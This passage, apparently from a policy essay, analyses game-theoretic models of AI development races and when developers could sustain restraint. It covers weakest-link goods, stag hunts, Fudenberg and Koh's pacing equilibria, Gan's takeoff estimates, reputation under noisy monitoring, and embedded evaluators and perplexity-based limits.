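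### Best effort and weakest effort

Most theories of collective goods, including Olson's, assume that the group gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. With a best-shot good, the group gets only the largest single contribution, and with a weakest-link good, it gets only the smallest.

Published safety research is often close to a best-shot good. If one developer finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it, and a second team that finds a worse method adds little. The cost of the discovery doesn't depend on how many companies use it, so Oliver and Marwell's argument applies too. One rich developer with enough to gain may pay for the work even if its rivals contribute nothing.

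That rich developer will still do less than would be best for the group, for the same reason that the largest property owner skipped the fourth stage. Hirshleifer found that this shortfall is larger for best-shot goods than for ordinary ones, and smaller for weakest-link goods. A member who contributes less than the others to a weakest-link good reduces what everyone gets, including that member, so free riding doesn't work. Harrison and Hirshleifer observed the same pattern in the laboratory (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

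A slower frontier is a weakest-link good, because the fastest developer sets the frontier. Suppose three equally advanced developers are willing to delay their next models by twelve months, six months and not at all. The frontier isn't delayed, and the first developer has given up a year for nothing. A developer with a six-month lead can hold the frontier still on its own by stopping, but only until a rival catches up.

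Accident prevention is between a weakest-link good and an ordinary one. If one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and another has a 10% chance, the combined risk is 10.9%. The careful developer can reduce this to 10% by eliminating its own risk, but any further reduction has to come from the careless one.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the earlier paper, showed that each party to a weakest-link good has a maximum it will contribute, however much the other offers. If one developer would accept a delay of at most four months and another would accept seven, they can achieve a delay of four months. But if each expects the other to delay by only two months, neither gains by offering more, so they may get stuck at two. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg found that several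 equilibria remain possible when each party knows only its own costs, and that even the best of them is inefficient.

The weakest-link model is encouraging because restraint can be an equilibrium even in a single round. Suppose a slower frontier is worth 4 points to each of two developers, and each loses 1 point by holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If either races, the frontier doesn't slow, so the racer gets 0 and a developer that held back loses 1. Neither has a reason to race if it expects the other to hold back.

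But this leaves out the competition for customers. If a developer that races alone also takes 5 points of business from its rival, it gets 5 instead of 3, while its rival falls to −6. In this example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the racer can take more than 3 points of business. When it takes 5 points, restraint under grim trigger requires a discount factor of at least 0.4. Whether developers need the threat of future retaliation therefore depends on how much business a company can win by racing while the others hold back.

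## What do models of AI races predict?

In the last example, two developers faced a prisoner's dilemma only if a lone racer could take enough business from its rival. Models of AI races add the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin the racer along with everyone else. If the catastrophe is likely or bad enough, the developers are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three possible games

Besides a prisoner's dilemma, the race could be a stag hunt or a deadlock. In a stag hunt, each developer does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and otherwise get a rabbit each. In a deadlock, both developers prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so neither has reason to want an agreement.

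A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares these games in a simple model. If neither side builds a superintelligent AI, nothing changes and each gets 0. If one or both try, the first to succeed loses control of its AI with probability q, which is a catastrophe for both. Otherwise, the winner gains and the loser lives under the winner's dominance. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

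Suppose winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 4 and a catastrophe costs 90. The table shows one side's payoffs.

| Chance of catastrophe (q) | Both restrain (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 9.0 | 2.1 | −4.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 0 | 5.0 | −1.7 | −8.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −10.0 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Stag hunt |

With these numbers the deadlock ends when q reaches about 3%, and the prisoner's dilemma ends at 10%. If W is the gain from winning and C the cost of a catastrophe, restraint is the best reply to restraint when

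$$qC > (1-q)W, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{W}{W+C}.$$

This condition doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. A side deciding whether to race against a restrained rival isn't going to lose, so it compares only victory and catastrophe.

The essay concludes that an agreement to hold back requires less pessimism than people suppose. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given figures at least that high. But the threshold depends on whose losses count. A company that cares only about profit can't lose more than everything it has. If winning would add nine times its present value, W is 9 and C is 1, so the threshold is 90%. At a 20% risk, such a company would even prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so a race that is a stag hunt for the people who run a company could be a deadlock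 for a shareholder who counts only the money.

Even in a stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. In this model the danger is the same whether one side races or both do, so a developer that holds back alone loses the race and is still exposed to the catastrophe.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, reached a similar result for two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. The first country to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates by neglecting safety, both pay a cost c. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

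$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c.$$

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating against a restrained rival. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 12 points. A shared cost of 10 is too small to deter acceleration. A shared cost of 15 is enough, because each country gets 70 under mutual restraint and would get 67 by accelerating alone.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will lose c anyway, and the other country gains the same 12 points by joining in. That gain depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 12 points to the shared loss, holding back would be the better choice even when the rival races.

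Abraham and colleagues also repeated the game, with a fixed chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress. If these returns are the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prizes are as above, grim trigger without a shared cost sustains restraint only if each round has at least a 75% chance of ending without AGI. A shared cost of 10 lowers that threshold to 19%. Fear of a catastrophe can therefore help sustain restraint even when the game will probably end soon, and even when that fear is too weak to produce restraint without repetition.

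### From a single race to a race in rounds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the AI race in which several teams compete once to build a transformative AI, with no later rounds. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, every team gets a payoff of 0.

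A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e measures the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, where s is the common safety level. But the cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the one case in n, with n teams, that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

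$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to the maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

If the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak takes risks for speed to make up for it, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. This result may not count against openness among developers, because these teams race only once and can't use what they learn to punish anyone. Where rivals can respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model below, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

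In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divided the race into rounds so that developers could respond to each other. A safe developer pays for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one moves at a higher speed s, but with probability q it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers can earn something in every round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than calculate their best choice.

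The simulation had three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. The last is tit for tat under another name.

When the race is short, the prize dwarfs everything earned on the way. If two safe developers each get half a point per unit of time, two unsafe ones get s(1 − q)/2 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets s(1 − q), and the safe one gets almost nothing. Mutual safety is better for both when q is above 1 − 1/s. For imitation to favour safety, though, a safe developer has to do better than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be either:

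$$\frac{1}{2} + 0 > s(1-q) + \frac{s(1-q)}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, the population drifts into racing, although everyone would do better if all developers were safe. Within this range, once q passes 67%, the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a safe developer is to be safe too. Restraint can still lose in a stag hunt if a developer that tries it alone stands to lose too much.

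The conditionally safe strategy doesn't help in a short race, where its threshold is the same 78%. It retaliates against an unsafe rival by matching its speed after one round, but by then the rival is a round ahead and keeps that lead until it takes the prize.

In a long race, the profits from each round outweigh the prize, and both safe strategies usually beat the unsafe one. Conditional safety does better than unconditional safety if outsiders rarely catch unsafe developers, so reciprocity is most useful in a long race with weak regulation. If outsiders usually catch them, unconditional safety does better, because a safe developer takes the whole market when its rival is caught, while a developer that has retaliated by racing may be caught too.

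Han and colleagues also found that in long races, some risk-taking raises welfare when setbacks are unlikely. But they measured welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so those risks may not be worth taking once the effects on other people are counted.

In Han and colleagues' main version, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar race and gives its payoffs. Two developers that are always safe get 59 points each, and two that always race get 68 each if they escape a setback. A developer that races against a safe rival gets 121.6 if it escapes a setback, and the rival gets 5.4. When the risk of a setback is below 51.5%, mutual racing is the only equilibrium between these two strategies. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual racing and mutual safety are both equilibria. Above 92.1%, a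 developer should be safe even if its rival races, because being safe guarantees it 5.4 points.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In these models, holding back does not give safety research time to catch up, though that is the whole purpose of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh build their model around that purpose. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of society's readiness, rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

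There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and its rate, called the hazard, grows as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance together at full speed, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which means moving along the threshold at speed g, each firm's profits grow at g(α − β) and neither runs any risk.

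Since the hazard keeps rising during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly as much as it is with the real, rising hazard. Call it h, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. Fudenberg and Koh write P and R for the values of pacing and racing, but those letters already stand for other payoffs here, so call them V<sub>pace</sub> and V<sub>race</sub>. For two tied firms at the threshold, per unit of current profit,

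$$V_{pace} = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad V_{race} = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+h}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

$$h \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If racing together would raise profits by 20% a year and pacing together by 10%, the effective hazard must be at least 10% a year. This condition is hard to meet, particularly for firms that expect to grow quickly.

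A firm that slows down alone gives up more. It loses growth from its own progress at the rate (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits as fast as before. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a rival that always races unless

$$h > (1-g)\alpha.$$

These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions. The table gives the regions in general and for the case α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

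| Effective hazard | In this case | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; tied firms cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing; permanent racing cannot last |

The lowest region resembles a deadlock, because both firms would rather race together than pace together. The middle region resembles a stag hunt, and grim trigger sustains pacing there under fairly general conditions whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. No region corresponds to the prisoner's dilemma. Each firm sees what the other does and can respond immediately, so a firm that breaks away never gets to race while its rival holds back.

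### Why a leader still races

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle region, and the discount rate is 3. For tied firms at the threshold, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400, and racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, so both firms would be better off pacing.

Now suppose one of them is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed of 0.5 while its rival moves at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. There is no danger during that time. The leader's profits over the period are worth 0.1504, and they stay constant because the gain from its own progress cancels the loss from its rival's.

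If the rival keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing as well. That race is worth 0.3448 when it begins, but discounting reduces this to 0.1892. The leader's total is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start. The leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, so it should race from the start if its rival is determined to race.

If the rival instead slows down once it has caught up, the rest of the game is worth 0.400, or 0.2195 after discounting, and the leader's total is about 0.370. Whether the leader was wrong to slow down depends only on what its rival does later. With these numbers, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will slow down after catching up. That threshold is fairly low, but it assumes the leader will find out immediately if its rival is still racing.

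If the follower slows down before it has caught up, the leader has to wait longer, which makes waiting less attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower therefore races until it draws level. Cooperation in this equilibrium involves one developer slowing down while the other speeds up, which an observer might mistake for a failure to cooperate.

Pacing also has to begin in time. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, even firms playing the pacing equilibrium will keep racing, because they would lose years of growth while waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster throughout.

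Faster progress on safety favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms moving at the threshold's speed give up less growth. Patience and a higher hazard also favour pacing. A safeguard that cut the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 but left g at 0.5 would therefore move the firms from the middle region into the one where they can only race.

### How much speed comes from rivalry?

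Fudenberg and Koh show when firms would race but not how much a race might shorten AI development. Gan (2026) tried to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before AI becomes most dangerous.

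| Scenario | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

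These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and set the value of a head start so that they would choose this. The first row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows show what would change if the rest of the scenario were right.

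Gan explains the difference between 18 and 69 months by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for a developer to accept it. In the race, the answer is about 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 points compensate for getting the rewards a month later. Another 0.5 are needed because each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The other 7.5 are needed because a developer that arrives a month later is less likely to become the market leader. Under a common rule, all three arrive together, so the delay doesn't change anyone's chance of leading, and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

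The chance of catastrophe is 75% when developers compete for a prize for speed and don't count all of the danger they create, and 6% under the common rule. These two forces multiply each other, so the share of the improvement that comes from removing the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If developers first start counting all of the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. Neither order gives the right answer, and the average of the two shares is 65%.

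If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%. Whether policy should focus mainly on the commercial prize or on holding developers responsible for shared danger therefore depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

One developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share alone, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what all three could achieve together. If the prize for leading is less valuable, rivals may instead speed up after a small act of restraint.

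Doing more safety research has a similar weakness. If every developer raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racers respond by putting the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For this reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, not to slow the race.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. Nobody could get ahead, because each developer would advance all the others' models along with its own. Real publication falls well short of this, since it is delayed, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read it too.

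There are two more reasons to treat the 69-month figure with caution. The developers in Gan's model care only about their worth at the end of the takeoff, so they lose no revenue while their AI systems barely improve, and they discount the future at only 3% a year. Less patient companies would agree on a faster pace. If the extra delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

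Each developer in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. None can punish a rival for speeding up, so a voluntary pledge has to fail. The model can be used to estimate what restraint would be worth, but not to test whether repeated interaction would sustain it.

### What the predictions depend on

The models differ on several points that decide their answers.

| Model | Players | Can they respond to one another? | Who suffers from a disaster? | How does safety improve? |
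|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | No | Everyone | Each team chooses its own level |
| Han and colleagues | Two developers, more in an extension | Yes, a round later | The racer, or everyone in an extension | Developers pay for it in each round |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | Only in the repeated version | Everyone | Holding back avoids a fixed cost |
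| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Yes, at once | Both firms | A threshold rises at a steady speed |
| Gan | Three developers, with two to five tested | No | Everyone | Knowledge builds up over time |

Most of the models predict that more developers mean more danger, though for different reasons. In Han and colleagues' short race, a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. In Gan's model, each newcomer is another rival from whom a faster developer can take the prize. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good.

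Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that extra teams reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that competition can also cause delay, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. It found that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as those of the frontier developers largely are.

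The most hopeful result, Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, comes from a model with two firms. It may apply quite well if Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers that matter. With half a dozen developers, a leader would have to believe that every close rival would pace after catching up, since a single rival that kept racing could take the lead.

All the arguments for delay assume that time makes AI safer. Gan found that if safety knowledge didn't build up, a slower takeoff would only lengthen the exposure to danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same speed whether or not the firms keep developing. But some safety researchers may need to study the newest models, so pacing could slow that rise. If it cut the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.2, the cutoffs in the worked case would rise from 0.5 and 1 to 0.8 and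 1.6, and pacing would require a considerably higher hazard.

The effect of a shared loss is less clear. It deters a developer from starting a race, because that developer would suffer from the disaster too. But it also means that staying out of a race offers no protection. Tan made this second point about the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. Investors facing great uncertainty usually benefit from waiting, but waiting is worth almost nothing to a country that would also suffer from its rival's failure.

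Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the loss is shared, a leader will slow down alone if the hazard is high enough. Only the most advanced firm creates danger in that model, so a leader that slows down makes the world safer until its rival catches up. In the 2026 essay's model, one side holding back does not change the danger. A shared catastrophe therefore encourages a developer to hold back alone only if doing so makes the catastrophe less likely.

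Finally, most of these models assume that all the players agree about the danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their limitations. If one developer puts the effective hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example at 0.3 and the other puts it at 0.9, the first will race whatever its rival does. The second would pace if its rival did too, but it will race against a rival that races, since it would hold back alone only if it put the hazard above 1. The first developer's lower estimate therefore leads both to race.

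## What does reputation add, and what must rivals be able to observe?

In the games described so far, only a developer's rivals punish it for racing, usually by racing too. Reputation lets people who weren't harmed punish it as well. A tourist who will never go back to a restaurant can still hurt its business by writing a bad review that future diners will read. Similarly, a developer that breaks a promise to one rival may lose the trust of everyone who hears about it.

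| Audience | What it can withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Joint research, shared testing and their own restraint | Giving up their own restraint makes the race worse |
| Staff | Their skills, which rivals would gladly hire | Many own shares in the company |
| Customers | Revenue | They can't easily tell how safe a model is |
| Investors | Money for computing power | They may prefer a company that races |
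| Governments | Contracts and permission to release models | They may want their own country's companies to go faster |

Suppose these audiences together cost a developer x points in every round after it races. The grim-trigger threshold then becomes

$$d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P+x}.$$

With the standard payoffs and x at 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Customers and staff can impose this penalty without racing, so it adds no danger. If investors instead reward the developer for racing, so x is −1, the threshold rises to 0.67. Reputation therefore supports restraint only if the audiences that matter most to a company want restraint.

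### Cooperation in a game that will end

Reputation also matters between rivals, particularly if they know when their dealings will end. Suppose two developers know they will play exactly 200 rounds. Neither can punish the other after the last round, so both race in it. Nothing they do in round 199 can then affect round 200, so they race in round 199 too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

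Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation even when the players know when the game will end. Suppose each developer sees a small chance that its rival will play tit for tat whatever its interests. A selfish developer then has a reason to do the same, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation.

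The arithmetic is simpler if the committed type plays grim trigger. Let p be the chance that the rival is committed, and n the number of rounds left. A developer that races now gets at most 5 points, and then 1 in each of the other n − 1 rounds, or n + 4 in total. If it instead holds back until its rival races or the last round arrives, it gets 3n + 2 against a committed rival and at least n − 1 against a selfish one. Holding back is better if

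$$p(3n+2) + (1-p)(n-1) > n+4, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{5}{2p} - \frac{3}{2}.$$

If p is 5%, both developers hold back while at least 49 rounds remain. They therefore cooperate for at least the first 152 rounds of a 200-round game and at least the first 952 of a 1,000-round game. The dangerous period at the end is the last 48 rounds in both games.

Cooperation breaks down near the end because a good reputation is worth less when fewer rounds remain. In the last round it is worth nothing, so a selfish developer races. With two rounds left, a selfish developer gains from holding back only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival is committed. A long record of restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do if it expects the game to end soon, since a selfish developer would have the same record.

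### When the signals are noisy

A developer can lose its reputation only if others find out what it did. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) asked how firms that had agreed on a price would discover that one of them was secretly charging less. They can't see its prices, so they must infer cheating from the customers they lose. But customers also leave for ordinary reasons, and the more often they do, the longer a cheat can go unnoticed. AI developers have a similar problem. If a rival's new model is surprisingly good, the rival may have broken a limit on training, or its researchers may have had a good idea.

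Suppose a developer that races sets off an alarm with probability b, and that a false alarm occurs with probability a when both developers hold back. If they respond to any alarm by racing for ever, the standard payoffs give a threshold of

$$d \ge \frac{1}{1+b-2a}.$$

With perfect monitoring, the minimum discount factor that sustains cooperation is 0.5. If the alarm misses half of all breaches, the threshold rises to 0.67. If there is also a false alarm in one round out of ten, it rises to 0.77. Once false alarms are at least half as likely as true ones, the threat of mutual racing can't deter cheating, however patient the developers are.

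Racing forever after a false alarm is wasteful. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a milder response. In their model, firms see only the market price, which may be low because a firm has secretly raised output or because demand has fallen. Whenever the price drops below a set level, the firms fight a price war for a fixed time and then cooperate again.

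Suppose two developers have d at 0.9 and an alarm that catches half of all breaches but also sounds falsely in one round out of ten. The shortest race that deters cheating then lasts five rounds. The developers hold back for ten rounds on average and then race for five, so they spend a third of their time racing even though neither has cheated. Both know that every alarm is false, but if they ignored alarms, each would gain by cheating.

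A price war at least lowers prices for customers, but five rounds of racing could cause the disaster that restraint was meant to prevent. Better monitoring helps a great deal. If it detected 90% of breaches and gave a false alarm only once in fifty rounds, two rounds of racing would be enough to deter breaches, and the developers would race about 4% of the time.

### The value of a hidden sprint

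Even perfectly accurate information can come too late. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress at once. In another version, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the resulting model after a fixed lag L, and only deployed models produce profits and danger.

Suppose one firm secretly moves at full speed, 1, while a second moves at the safety threshold's speed, g. If the second firm finds out after time L, the first has a lead of (1 − g)L. The second can retaliate by moving at full speed too, which stops the lead from growing but doesn't reduce it, because both firms have the same top speed.

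If the hazard above the threshold is a constant h, the hidden sprint is worth

$$\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+h)s}\,ds + e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+h)s}\,ds.$$

The first term covers the time before the rival notices. The second covers the race that follows, and its multiplier, e<sup>β(1−g)L</sup>, is the lasting benefit of the lead. In the middle region of risk, where both racing and pacing can be equilibria, pacing remains an equilibrium only if L is no longer than the critical length at which the sprint is worth as much as pacing.

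To put this in months, suppose that a firm's full-speed progress raises its own profits at a rate of 100% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 90% a year. Both firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Hazard above the safety threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | No lag is short enough |
| 6% | 2.6 months |
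| 10% | 11.5 months |
| 20% | 31 months |
| 50% or more | Any lag |

The right detection lag therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. Cutting it from a year to six months would make pacing possible if the hazard were between about 7.5% and 10%. Outside that range, the cut wouldn't change whether pacing could survive. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so faster detection can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

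### Learning that a rival has stopped

Developers also need to know when a rival has kept its word. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this with a different model, in which each of two firms advances at full speed until it decides to stop for good. The danger continues until both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

The firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to disaster until the rival notices and follows. If the rival takes too long to notice, stopping first isn't worth it, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they race past the point at which they should have stopped. The overshoot is proportional to the average delay.

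In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, any average delay under 15 years is short enough to rule out endless racing. But the case assumes a hazard so high that a race would last only a year on average before disaster, and it assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational.

Now suppose each firm fears that its rival is a type that will never stop, the reverse of Kreps and colleagues' committed cooperator. If each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop, faster news can do harm as well as good:

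- If the average delay is more than about 2.3 years, both firms can stop on the same date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long.
- If the delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, each would rather keep racing until it has proof. Neither stops, and the race ends in disaster.
- If the delay is less than about 7 months, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

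A partial improvement in transparency can therefore make restraint harder. But in this example, the problem disappears if each firm thinks its rival is at least 12% likely to stop. If they put the chance below about 5%, they race no matter how quickly they can detect what the other is doing. A developer's reputation for keeping its promises would make quick detection more useful to its rivals.

### Evaluators inside the companies

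The main measure developers offered in 2026 was the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with much the same access as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not other companies did.

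In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and a workspace. METR publishes its own findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic," 2026), Anthropic can't veto these findings but can require METR to redact sensitive details.

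Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Other developers may follow, since signatories of the September 2026 White House accord pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. How much this shortens the detection lag depends on what each company lets these outside reviewers see and how soon they can publish it.

METR has already assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. A rival trying to check a promise to slow down would find a range that wide difficult to use.

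METR published this estimate in November 2026, about 13 months after the faster period began. That lag is too long to sustain pacing in the example above, where the hazard is 10% a year. Rivals could have noticed some of the change earlier from Anthropic's public models, and evaluators who stay permanently should be able to report sooner.

Redaction is a separate difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, and rivals may not need the evidence if they trust METR's verdict, but they then depend on METR's reputation instead of Anthropic's. It helps that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment.

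### The dispute over perplexity

Evaluators also need an agreed measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position i, its score over N tokens is

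$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i.$$

Researchers also call this the loss. A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text, and before they train it further to carry out tasks.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this score, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be, but he expected transformative new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim, 2026).

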